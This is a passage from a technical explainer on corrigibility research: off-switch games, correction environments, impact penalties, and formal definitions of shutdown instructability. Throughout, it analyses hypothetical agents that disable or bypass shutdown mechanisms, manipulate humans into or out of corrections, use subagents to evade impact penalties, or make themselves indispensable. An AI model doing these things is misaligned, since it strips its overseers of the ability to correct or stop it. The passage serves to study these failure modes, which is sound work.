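If she can see the full version number, she can approve type B code on 1.1 and still refuse it on 1.0, where it is worth −5. But she does not see the code type, so she wrongly blocks type A code on 1.0, where it is worth 1, and wrongly allows it on 1.1, where it is worth −2. The agent therefore does better to run type A code without asking and wait only with type B, which raises the payoff to 8/6 = 4/3. If the agent had kept waiting every time, the payoff would have risen only to 7/6.

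Taking information away from the agent can also make it wait less. In another example, the agent offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. She knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the agent sees how many bugs there are. Again all combinations are equally likely.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

An agent that can tell all three cases apart acts alone only when there are many bugs, since both kinds of programmer then benefit. Otherwise it waits, and the novice approves while the expert refuses. The agent therefore acts exactly when this helps the programmer, and the payoff is 11/6. If the agent cannot tell "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases and waits only when there are few bugs. The payoff falls to 10/6, but always waiting would yield just 9/6.

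In all these examples, the best payoff rises or stays the same as a player learns more, and Garber and colleagues prove that this holds in general. They define "learning less" as adding noise to each player's observation separately, or with the help of a shared random draw. Other changes can remove detail and still raise the best payoff. In one of their games, each player sees one of two numbers, the action is good only when the numbers differ, and the best payoff is 3/4. The best payoff rises to 1 if the human is told only whether the numbers differ and the agent is told nothing. Learning more can make the agent wait more often or less often, because new information makes new combinations of outcomes possible, and the best of these may require either.

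The obvious remedy is to let the agent tell the human what it sees. If it can send her its whole observation without any penalty, then in at least one optimal pair of policies the agent always waits for her decision. In the File Deletion Game, a one-word message giving the code type is enough. The human then approves exactly the code that works, and the payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2, which is more than the agent could achieve by acting alone.

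A channel that is too narrow can have the opposite effect. In one of Garber and colleagues' games, the agent sees one of two rare cases or a common one, and the human sees one of four equally likely situations. The table gives each payoff multiplied by the probability of its column, so the figures can be added and divided by four to get the expected payoff. The original game has 1 where the table has 1.5; the change breaks a tie between always waiting and the policy described below.

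| | Rare case 1 | Rare case 2 | Common case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Situation 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Situation 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Situation 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, the agent always waits and the human approves only in situation 4, for a payoff of 30/4. With two possible messages, the agent does best to tell the human which rare case it has seen and to act alone in the common case, for a payoff of 39.5/4. With three messages, it can report everything, so it always waits again and the payoff is 41.5/4. The rare cases can be made arbitrarily rare, so adding a second message can turn an agent that always waits into one that almost never does.

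Restricting what the human can tell the agent can also reduce waiting. In a game with twenty equally likely states, an agent that receives a one-bit message from the human waits in two fifths of cases, and the payoff is 1.3. Without the message, it waits in one fifth of cases, and the payoff is 1. The agent replaces waiting with switching itself off, so it defers less often without resisting shutdown. A designer who measures only how often an agent waits could not distinguish this agent from one that bypasses its switch.

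### A human who ignores what waiting reveals

When the agent waits for approval only with modern code, the human can infer from a request that the code is modern. The odd results might therefore occur only because the players coordinate through this signal. Garber and colleagues test this with a human who decides purely on her own observation and infers nothing from the agent's request. They consider her fairly realistic, since experiments on games without prior coordination find that people usually reason only one or two steps ahead about other players.

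The results about better-informed humans and less-informed agents still hold, with the same examples. The operating-system owner and the programmer would make the same decisions whether or not they considered why the agent was asking.

But information can now reduce the payoff. Suppose there are three situations and two types of code, all equally likely, with these payoffs:

| | Type A | Type B |
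|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Situation 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Situation 3 | −4 | −4 |

A human who sees the exact situation approves only in situation 1, because situation 2 looks bad on average. The agent then always waits, and the payoff is 2/6. If she can tell only whether she is in situation 3, she approves in situations 1 and 2, which together look good on average. The agent then waits with type A code and switches itself off with type B, and the payoff is 3/6. An agent that could choose what she sees would therefore have a reason to give her the less precise view. Garber and colleagues compare such an agent to those that interfere with a human's observations in Emmons and colleagues' assistance games.

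The game is much easier to solve when the human ignores the agent's reasons. A program can compute her decision for each observation, and then the agent's best reply, in time polynomial in the size of the game. For two fully rational players, deciding whether any policy pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

The proof translates MAX-CUT, a standard hard problem, into an off-switch game. MAX-CUT is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In the game, each player sees a random point. Acting is beneficial if a link joins the two points and disastrous if they are the same point. The agent therefore never acts alone, and the human never approves at a point where the agent would wait. The best policies divide the points into two groups, and the payoff equals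 the number of links between them, so finding these policies would solve MAX-CUT.

### Acting alone for the human's benefit

The agent that runs legacy code without asking prevents a correction the human might have made, and it has an incentive to do so. It is not corrigible under desideratum D2. Yet its policy is the best one for her, and it gives her 0.75 more per request than an agent that always waits.

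In the game, the agent acts by disabling or bypassing the switch, so the human cannot stop it if she later learns something that the model leaves out. Even if she would always ask for shutdown when she had reason to, the agent may never give her the opportunity. One could argue that this is delegation and not resistance, since the human knows the agent's policy and would choose it herself. But an employer who tells an assistant not to ask about routine matters can later withdraw that permission.

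Garber and colleagues give two reasons to care about such cases. First, it is useful to know when an agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown would be good. Second, the payoff u may not capture everything the human wants, because most ways of writing down payoffs cannot express complex preferences, so a policy that maximises u could be bad for her.

The outcome of the File Deletion Game depends heavily on whether the agent has the right payoffs. Suppose the agent believes that legacy code fails harmlessly on version 2.0, with a payoff of −1, when it actually destroys data, with a payoff of −12. The agent still runs legacy code without asking, and the average payoff is (3 − 12 + 5)/4 = −1. If it always waited, a human who knew about the problem would refuse every request and get 0. This example combines Carey's objection with Garber and colleagues' result. Private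 information gives the agent a reason to bypass the human, and a mistake in the agent's model makes bypassing her harmful when she can no longer correct the mistake.

### One round, shared payoffs, free feedback

Garber and colleagues assume that the game lasts one round, that both players have the same payoffs, that asking carries no penalty and that the human is rational. They see their results as a warning because the trouble appears even under these favourable conditions. They leave open how often examples like theirs occur in practice. Their results describe optimal play, which a real learning algorithm may not reach.

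The assumption that asking for feedback carries no penalty matters most for the reassuring results. When the agent's observation is redundant, the theorem guarantees only that always waiting is among the best policies. Acting alone may be equally good, for instance when the agent already knows that the human would approve, and any penalty for asking would then make acting better.

Two later models change the structure of the game. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends it to many steps and replaces the single shared payoff with ranked objectives. *The Oversight Game* (2025) omits uncertainty about preferences and studies when a human with limited capacity should step in.

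Agrawal and colleagues add a second agent. In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and the manager's β is 1. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and their joint value is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. Since 0.48 is below the threshold of 0.5, each agent would wait for the manager if the other agent were switched off. But waiting lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to do harm. Each agent therefore launches its own campaign to rule that out, and the only stable outcome in which neither agent randomises is that both bypass the manager. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the joint value were the sum of the two campaigns' values, agents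 that would each wait on their own would also wait together, but that adding even a small constant to that sum can change an agent's choice.

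## A correction problem with a do-nothing action

An agent can resist correction even when nobody has private information or is uncertain about anything. The AI safety researcher Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, shows this in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* (2021) with an environment small enough to solve by hand. The human corrects the agent by installing a new policy rather than shutting it down, and the agent knows from the start which policy it will be.

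The environment has three places, A, B and C, and an episode lasts ten steps. The agent starts at B. On its first step it can move left, move right, do nothing (a no-op, written ∅) or disable the correction mechanism. If it disables the mechanism, it can move freely among the three places until the episode ends. After any of the other three actions, the human installs a policy that leads to A, and the agent's choices no longer make a difference. The agent receives a single reward at the end, based only on its final state.

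The first step determines whether the agent is corrigible to the new policy:

- It is weakly corrigible if at least one of its optimal policies does not disable the mechanism.
- It is strictly corrigible if none of its optimal policies disables the mechanism.

An agent that is only weakly corrigible may be indifferent between allowing the correction and preventing it, so its choice depends on how it breaks ties.

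### How often an optimal agent allows correction

The agent can finish in four states: at A after a correction, or at A, B or C without one. Suppose the reward can differ between all four, so it can depend on whether the human has corrected the agent. For example, the four states could have rewards 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order. Allowing the correction leads to corrected A, while disabling the mechanism lets the agent choose among the other three. The agent therefore strictly prefers correction only if corrected A has the 10, which is true of 6 of the 24 possible assignments, or one in four. If more than one state has the highest reward, correction can at best tie. So for any reward function, allowing correction is strictly optimal for at most 1/4 of its permutations.

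If the reward depends only on the place, A is worth the same with or without a correction. That leaves one value for each of the three places, and A has the single highest value in at most 1/3 of the permutations. Even then the agent is only weakly corrigible, because it could also disable the mechanism and walk to A by itself, so strict corrigibility is impossible with such a reward. Ties make weak corrigibility more common, and if all three places are worth the same, every policy is optimal.

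With n places and enough time to reach them all, the two fractions become 1/(n + 1) and 1/n. For 99 places, an optimal agent strictly prefers correction for at most one permutation in a hundred.

These fractions count reward functions and do not give the probability that a designer will choose a bad one, since a designer who wants the agent at A can give corrected A the highest reward. But TurnTrout points out that the correction then adds no new information, because the agent's reward already favored A. People want to be able to correct an agent because they are unsure what its goal should be. A correction can decide between several places that share the highest reward, but the designer has to make those rewards exactly equal.

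### A reward that works for every correction

Ideally the agent would accept whichever policy the human installs, whether it leads to A, B or C. If the reward depends only on the place, weak corrigibility to all three policies requires each place to be worth at least as much as the other two. The reward must then be the same in all three places, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one over another.

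A reward that depends on correction seems to do better. If every corrected state is worth 1 and every other state is worth 0, the agent strictly prefers to allow the correction, whichever state it leads to. TurnTrout then changes the environment so that the human leaves the agent alone by default, but the agent can manipulate her into correcting it.

| | Agent doesn't interfere | Agent interferes |
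|---|---|---|
| Human corrects it by default | 1 | 0 (disables the mechanism) |
| Human leaves it alone by default | 0 | 1 (manipulates her) |

A strictly corrigible agent would not interfere, whether or not the human corrects by default. This requires a corrected state to have a higher reward than an uncorrected one if she corrects by default, and a lower reward if she doesn't, so no fixed reward on final states can meet both requirements.

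The "VNM" in the title refers to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, under which an agent whose preferences between gambles meet four consistency conditions acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. A reward on final states fixes one such set of preferences, which stays the same when the environment's dynamics change. Strict corrigibility in both environments would require preferences over final states that no utility function can represent.

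A commenter on the post objects that utility indifference avoids the problem. They add final states in which the human has not corrected the agent and the agent has not disabled the correction mechanism. Compensation then makes these states worth as much as the corrected ones, and states with a disabled mechanism are worth less than both, so the agent never disables the mechanism and gains nothing by manipulating the human. TurnTrout replies that manipulation is still weakly optimal, because the agent doesn't lose anything by it either. The commenter agrees that a ranking of final states cannot rule out manipulation. Suppose the human is about to decide on a correction by herself, but the agent first manipulates her into the same decision and then erases her memory of the manipulation. The final state is the same as if she had decided by herself, so an agent that cares only about final states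 has no reason not to manipulate her.

Another objection is that a utility function can score the whole history instead of the final state. It could assign 0 to every history in which the agent disables the mechanism, and every other history a positive number that depends on the final place. The agent then keeps the mechanism and has no reason to seek correction, although manipulation may still score equally well. TurnTrout considers this a hack because it directly forbids the unwanted action. The commenter who raised the objection argues instead that corrigibility may need such prohibitions, because it concerns how an agent reaches a state rather than which state it reaches.

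The discussion also gives an example of repeated corrections, in which an agent in a hallway should walk right when a switch is set to R and left when it is set to L. If the human changes her mind twice, the agent passes the same spot again with the switch in its original position. An agent that always moves to states it values more can never return to a state it has left, so a single ranking of states cannot produce this behaviour. The agent could behave this way if each correction rewrote its utility function.

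### Simplifications in the environment

The human gets only one chance to correct the agent. The agent plans optimally with a perfect model, and it treats the correction as an outside force that will control it after the first step. Treating correction this way avoids the difficult question of how an agent should reason about changes to itself.

The most important simplification is that the installed policy doesn't depend on the state. Suppose instead that the human installs a policy leading to A if the agent moves left, to B if it does nothing and to C if it moves right. If the reward depends only on the place, an agent that prefers C can move right and let the human correct it to C, so it doesn't need to disable anything. As the correction varies more with the state, the agent has less reason to avoid correction and more opportunity to steer it. TurnTrout therefore traces resistance and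 manipulation to the same cause.

In 2023 TurnTrout added a note describing the post as "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". TurnTrout argues that in practice a reward mostly serves to adjust a neural network during training, and that the trained system need not pursue that reward or behave optimally. The same criticism applies to any model that treats a trained system's reward function as its goal. The argument about final states still holds for agents that do maximise a fixed utility function.

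### What a no-op stands for

When the agent takes the no-op action in the three-place environment, time passes and the human does what she would do by default. Doing nothing allows the correction only because she acts without the agent's help.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an analysis of an off-switch game with several possible actions, also gives the robot a no-op, which lets it skip a round. This has the same effect as switching itself off in a one-round game, but in a longer game the robot can still act later. A robot that has been told to switch off may then do nothing until it has more information. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* classes this as non-corrigible behaviour, though perhaps a near miss.

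A no-op can also be hypothetical. The agent works out what would have happened if it had done nothing, and the designer uses that outcome as a baseline for scoring what the agent actually does. A null policy extends this idea by having the agent do nothing at every step.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use an imagined do-nothing action to make an agent easier to correct. They consider designers who give an agent the wrong reward function, notice the mistake and replace it. By then, a factory robot may have broken equipment it needs for the right goal. If the robot preserves its ability to pursue many goals, it will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody yet knows what that is.

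The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. Qᵢ(s, a) is the long-run value the agent could obtain under the i-th of them if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward as well as possible. The penalty for an action is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

with the sum running over the auxiliary rewards. The agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where Scale(s) is usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This method is called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The auxiliary rewards can be random, and in one of the experiments five of them were enough to prevent side effects.

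The absolute value in AUP's penalty matters for shutdown. An agent that is running can achieve more than one that is switched off, so avoiding a shutdown increases its abilities. A penalty only on decreases in ability would not discourage this. AUP penalises changes in either direction, so it discourages the agent both from preventing a shutdown that would have happened by default and from causing one that wouldn't.

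In the three-place environment, this produces the reversal that no fixed reward could produce. Suppose finishing at C earns 1, finishing elsewhere earns 0, and λ is 2. Each place has an auxiliary reward worth 1 if the agent can still get there and 0 if it can't. A corrected agent is stuck where it is, while a free one can reach all three places. The penalty is the average difference between these values in the final state and in the state that ten no-ops would have produced.

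| Human's default | Agent's plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct it to A | do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct it to A | disable the mechanism, walk to C | 1 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Correct it to A | manipulate her into choosing C | 1 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Leave it alone | walk to C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave it alone | get her to correct it to C | 1 | 2/3 | −1/3 |

The agent accepts a correction that happens by default, but it does not seek out other corrections. TurnTrout explains that the AUP reward changes with the environment's dynamics, which contain information about what people want. If the penalty is too weak (λ below 1.5 in this example), the agent disables the mechanism. TurnTrout does not consider AUP a solution, because it encourages an agent to accept shutdown only in a narrow range of situations, such as when doing nothing leads to immediate shutdown.

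### Choosing a baseline

AUP belongs to a family of methods. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the methods' common form as a specified reward minus λ times the distance between the actual state and a baseline state. The methods differ in how they measure distance and which baseline they use.

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, but it works badly when the world changes by itself. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Nobody can restore the starting state once he has eaten it, so the agent takes the dish off the belt on its way to its own goal, a behavior known as interference.

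The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of the belt and the agent receives a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is intact. It therefore puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, describes this offsetting problem more generally. Under this baseline, an agent that has already had a large effect on the world should reverse it as far as possible, no matter how much harm the reversal does.

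One could keep rewarding the agent as long as the vase remains intact. Lindner and colleagues warn that this gives the agent a new incentive to prevent shutdown, because it keeps earning rewards after finishing the task.

The stepwise inaction baseline, which AUP uses, compares each action with doing nothing on that step only. The agent is penalized for each change once, so it gains nothing by undoing the change later, even when it should. Lindner and colleagues discuss an example from later work by Krakovna and others, in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door, so it has no reason to close it.

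Doing nothing may also be dangerous. If an agent is driving on a winding road, a no-op at any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent then receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues consider designing safe baselines for such tasks an open problem. They also note that in a chaotic environment almost any action leads to a state far from the baseline, so the penalty either keeps the agent from acting or is too weak to prevent harm.

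An agent may also get around the stepwise baseline by creating a subagent. According to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, this completely undermines every impact measure that uses the baseline. Desideratum D4, which concerns obedient successors, therefore needs a separate solution.

### The off-switch gridworld

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, including one called Correction. The episode ends after two steps, before the agent can reach its goal, unless the agent disables an off switch. The best outcome is therefore for the agent to leave the switch alone and miss the goal.

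The penalty formula given above fails this test. Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the value of taking one no-op and then doing whatever is best for the i-th auxiliary reward. If that reward is for staying on, the agent will disable the switch on the second step. The formula therefore compares disabling the switch now with disabling it one step later, and the difference is small. Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their setting of γ = 0.996. If the agent also earns the reward during the step it waits, the difference is zero.

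Their solution is to look further ahead with a model of the environment. The agent predicts what will happen if it takes the action and then does nothing until step 9, and if it does nothing throughout. It then compares the auxiliary values at the end of each prediction. The agent is still running at step 9 if it disables the switch but is off if it does nothing, so the penalty for disabling the switch is large.

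Turner and colleagues compared this agent with versions that lacked one of its features. They also tested relative reachability, an earlier method that uses the inaction baseline and penalises the agent for making other states harder to reach. "Yes" means the agent achieved the best outcome.

| Agent | Leaves the off switch alone | Doesn't put the vase back | Doesn't interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
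| AUP with predictions | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP without predictions | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, decreases only | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | yes | yes |

Only the full version passed every test, with 30 random auxiliary rewards and λ = 0.67. The version without predictions left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. At those values, finishing the task brings a negative reward, so the agent doesn't try to reach the goal.

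Krakovna and colleagues ran the same kind of test and also found that, with the inaction baseline, agents using relative reachability or AUP disabled the switch when penalized only for decreases, but not when penalized for changes in both directions. Unlike in the table, all of their agents with the starting-state baseline left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible and so makes the starting state unreachable. They add that their results do not carry over to a gridworld in which an interrupted agent gets stuck instead of the episode ending. Whether an agent accepts shutdown can therefore depend on how the programmer represents shutdown, even when the baseline stays the same.

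To use AUP this way, a designer has to provide a meaningful no-op and a model that predicts its consequences several steps ahead. The planning agents in these experiments had perfect models. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adapts the penalty to hidden states by calculating it from beliefs.

### When the human reacts to an idle agent

In Correction, the shutdown comes after two steps whatever else the agent does. A human may respond differently to a working agent than to an idle one, and the baseline then includes her reaction to the idle agent.

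The ten-step job shows how much this matters. Working earns 1 per step, the machine has a fault with probability 0.3, and disabling the button uses up the first step. Suppose the designer adds a penalty of 12 times the difference between the probability that the agent is still on at the end and the probability that it would have been on if it had idled throughout. The table gives the agent's expected total for three ways the human might behave.

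| Human's behaviour after step 1 | Idle | Work normally | Disable the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses if there is a fault | 0 | 7.3 | 5.4 |
| Presses only if a faulty machine has run | 0 | 3.7 | 9 |
| Presses if a faulty machine has run or the machine is idle | 0 | −1.1 | −3 |

If the human inspects every machine, an idle agent is as likely to be shut down as a working one. Only disabling the shutdown button changes that likelihood, so the agent works normally and leaves the button alone.

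If a fault shows only when the machine runs, an idle agent is never shut down. Allowing a shutdown now counts as a departure from the baseline, which the agent can avoid by disabling the button. The penalty was meant to make the agent safer, but it increases the advantage of disabling the button from 1.7 to 5.3. A stepwise baseline with predictions gives the same result with these two kinds of human.

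If she also switches off idle machines, the baseline is an agent that is off. Any plan that keeps the agent running carries a heavy penalty, so the agent does nothing until she presses the button. This violates D3, which rules out causing the press.

With a starting-state baseline, the agent would disable the button in all three cases, because the agent was on at the start and the penalty covers only whether it stays on. If the starting state also included a working button, the agent would be penalised for disabling it. Krakovna and colleagues explain their own result this way.

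An agent that does nothing also differs from one that was never there. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. For example, a supervisor may investigate a robot that stands motionless on the factory floor, which she would not do if the robot had never been installed. A designer choosing between these baselines needs to know how people would react in each case.

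### Harms's null policy

AUP compares what the agent can achieve with and without its action. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, proposed comparing what the human can achieve under the agent's policy and under a null policy, π₀, in which the agent does nothing.

Harms defines a person's power as the extent to which she gets what she values because of what she does. For a given set of values, her power is the expected value of the outcome when her action follows from those values, minus the expected value when her action follows from other values drawn at random. For example, a queen values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time, the average value of her meal is 44.5. If she ordered based on random values,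 the average would be 13.3, so her power is about 31. If the servants always bring what she orders, her power rises to about 57. If they read her body language and bring pizza whatever she orders, her power is zero even though she always gets her favourite food.

The empowerment of a policy π is her expected power under π minus her expected power under π₀, averaged over possible values. Harms then defines

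corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

where P(V | π) is the probability distribution over the values she will have under policy π. The function sim measures how similar the two distributions are, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. It is supposed to discourage the agent from changing what she wants.

The objection to this use of the null policy is that people's values would also change if the agent did nothing. An agent that teaches its owner philosophy at her request may lose points for helping her reach views she is glad to have. An agent that protects her from a propagandist may also lose points, because the propagandist would have influenced her under the null policy. To keep its score high, it might have to manipulate her as the propagandist would have. Harms raises a similar problem over longer periods. If the agent did nothing, its owner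 would probably replace it with another AI. If that AI would have changed her values, the agent has a reason to make the same changes.

Harms responded by limiting the comparison to the present moment, as if a random event had frozen the agent for a minute. This resembles the move from the inaction baseline to the stepwise one. A person's values change very little in a minute, so the agent could build her a fortress against propaganda without losing much. But an agent that influenced her gradually would also lose little at any one moment.

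Harms later abandoned the whole measure because of the minus sign in the definition of power. The subtracted term covers cases where the person's action matches her values. A powerful agent can raise its score by making the world terrible in those cases and doing as she asks only when her action and values don't match, though in real life they usually do. This is the same kind of error that led to the rule of thumb about negative signs and utility functions in the discussion of utility indifference.

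### Measuring how much the human can change

*Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, the same author's sequel to the three-place environment, treats corrigibility as a matter of degree and needs no baseline. An agent is more corrigible if the human can redirect it to A or B than if she can redirect it only to A.

The model is a game between a human and an AI, each with a policy. In every step both act, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed function f determines each player's next policy from the current policy, the state and the two actions. Typing a new program into a terminal, for instance, might replace the AI's policy. Neither player has to be maximising anything. The corrigibility of the AI's policy at time t, measured at a later time n, is

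max I(πₜᴴ; πₙᴬ | sₜ, πₜᴬ)

Here πₜᴴ is the human's policy at time t, and πₙᴬ is the AI's policy at time n. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one policy reveals about the other. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the policies the human can think of.

If the human's policy fully determines the AI's later policy, the measure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of policies she can install. In the three-place environment, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, if she can choose between policies leading to A, B and C. It is 1 bit if she can choose between only two, and 0 if the AI disables the mechanism. Manipulation also lowers the measure when it makes her choice irrelevant. For example, if she must install one of two new policies and the AI's manipulation cancels the change a quarter of the time, the measure falls from 1 bit to 0.75.

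The definition distinguishes correction from imitation. An AI with a fixed policy of jumping left whenever the human jumps left scores zero, because it responds to her actions but she cannot change its policy. The definition also treats persuasion as harmless if the human could have chosen to ignore it.

A high score doesn't mean the AI does what she wants. An AI that always adopts the opposite of the policy she asks for gets the highest possible score, because her request still determines the result. An AI could also score high if it killed her just before installing the policy she had chosen.

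Comments on the proposal add counterexamples. An AI could score highly by letting the human change its behaviour in millions of situations that will never arise, while refusing any change that matters. The measure also counts choices she would never make, because it takes a maximum over everything she could do. An AI that obeyed only people who first agreed to be tortured forever would therefore score highly, although nobody would give it an order.

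The measure also ignores whether the available policies are any good. One commenter imagines 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. A human who can install only the good policies has about 100 bits of influence, while one who can install only the bad ones has about 166. The commenter suggests giving more weight to changes the human might want and accounting for the effort she would need to find and make them. The commenter also thinks non-obstruction, which Carey and Everitt analyse in their work on human control, captures what people care about much better than this measure does.

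The measure's author accepts most of these criticisms and describes the measure as a way to quantify one aspect of corrigibility, not as a goal for an AI. The measure is hard to calculate for a real system, and its author considers it "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against".

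## Shutdown instructability: defining control through what the human knows

A human can have a lot of influence over an agent and still be harmed by it if she doesn't know when to use that influence. Carey and Everitt's definition of control therefore depends on what she knows. Their property, shutdown instructability, is a variant of corrigibility for a single shutdown request. It requires that the agent obey the request, that the human make it whenever she has reason to, and that shutting down do her no harm. Together these conditions guarantee that she does not lose on average, whatever goal the agent has.

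### A causal model of a chatbot

Carey and Everitt use structural causal influence models, which consist of variables joined by arrows. Each variable the agent does not control has a function that computes its value from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and independent random noise. For a decision variable, the agent's policy supplies this function, and the parents are what the agent can observe when it decides. Once the policy is specified, one can ask what would have happened if some variable had taken a different value while all the noise stayed the same.

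A shutdown problem is any such model that contains the chain D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U introduced earlier (first decision, human request, second decision, shutdown, human utility). D₂ and S are separate because the agent's decision may not determine whether shutdown happens. For example, subagents that the agent built at D₁ may keep running after it decides to shut down, or the human may pull the plug, so that her request stops the agent whatever it decides.

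The running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. Half of all users benefit from the conversation (L = 1) and half are harmed by it (L = 0). The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user. If it doesn't, she asks it to continue (H = 1) when she benefits and to shut down (H = 0) when she is harmed, so H = L. Manipulation reverses her request, so H = 1 − L. The chatbot then decides whether to close or carry on, for instance by opening a new chat window. Carrying on is worth 1 to a user who benefits and −1 to one who is harmed, and closing is worth 0.

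A respect-and-obey chatbot leaves the user's judgement alone and does what she asks, while a manipulate-and-invert chatbot gets her to reverse her request and then does the opposite of what she asks. Both continue with exactly the users who benefit, so both have an expected value of 1/2 to the user.

Each diagram is a snapshot of a longer process, so a designer has to check one for every step. In the ten-step job, an agent that would stop at step 5 might not stop at step 6. The diagram for step 5 treats everything the agent did in steps 1 to 4 as D₁, including any attempt to disable the button. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a looser definition, under which an agent may resist shutdown for a while, or improperly influence the decision, as long as it shuts down later. The paper describes shutdown instructability as stronger and more nuanced because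 it rules out such behavior.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Let x stand for everything the human can see when she decides on her request, and let U₀ be the utility she would have had in the same circumstances if the agent had shut down. A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If she asks for shutdown, the agent is certain to shut down.
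- Vigilance: for every x that can occur, if E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x], then H = 0. She asks for shutdown whenever, on what she knows, stopping is better.
- Caution: E[U₀] ≥ 0. On average, shutting down leaves her no worse off than a neutral level of utility, which the modeller sets to 0.

Because obedience uses the intervention do(H = 0), it also covers shutdown requests that the human would never otherwise make. Carey and Everitt call a policy weakly shutdown instructable if it meets the other two conditions and obeys at least the requests that actually occur. An agent that talks every user out of requesting shutdown trivially satisfies this weaker obedience condition.

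A tester can check obedience by inserting a shutdown request and observing how the model responds. *ShutdownMod* (2026) does this by replaying recorded runs of AI agents and inserting requests at different points. Each request is in effect an intervention on H in one of the step-by-step diagrams. But the method doesn't show whether a real user would have known when to ask, or whether stopping would have harmed her.

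A vigilant human may ask for shutdown more often than necessary, and one who always asks is vigilant even if she knows nothing. Both expectations are calculated under the agent's actual policy, including what it will do after her request, so the more she knows about that policy, the less often she needs to ask.

In the chatbot example, closing is worth 0, so every policy is cautious. The table shows the four ways of combining the two decisions.

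| Policy | Obedient | User vigilant | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | yes | yes | 1/2 |
| Respect and invert | no | yes | −1/2 |
| Manipulate and obey | yes | no | −1/2 |
| Manipulate and invert | no | yes | 1/2 |

If the chatbot is disobedient, it can stay with exactly the users it harms even when they make the right requests. If it is obedient but its users are not vigilant, the ones it harms ask it to stay, and it does. In the last row, a harmed user also asks the chatbot to stay, but she counts as vigilant because it will close anyway, so she would gain nothing by asking it to close. This policy fails only because it is disobedient.

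The caution condition addresses agents that make themselves indispensable. Suppose the chatbot takes over a user's business accounts and keeps them in a form nobody else can read. Shutting it down would now give her a utility of −3, while keeping it running gives her −1. She is vigilant, since she has no reason to ask for shutdown, and the chatbot would obey if she did. She is still worse off by 1. The policy fails the caution condition because E[U₀] is −3.

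### Why the human does not lose on average

The proof that these conditions protect the human (Proposition 6) divides the possible values of x into two groups. In the first, E[U | x] is less than E[U₀ | x]. Vigilance means that she asks for shutdown in these cases, and obedience means that the agent shuts down, so she gets U₀. In the second group, E[U | x] is at least E[U₀ | x] by definition. Averaging over both groups gives

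E[U] ≥ E[U₀] ≥ 0

where the last step is caution. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's goal or how it plans.

The converse is false, since the manipulate-and-invert chatbot benefits its users without being instructable. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* shows that corrigibility in Soares and colleagues' sense neither implies benefit to the human nor follows from it. For example, a chatbot may obey perfectly and still do harm if its users never bother to close it. To rule this out, *Core Safety Values* applies Proposition 6 to its own off-switch game, but it assumes that the human is vigilant, whereas Carey and Everitt require the agent's policy to ensure vigilance.

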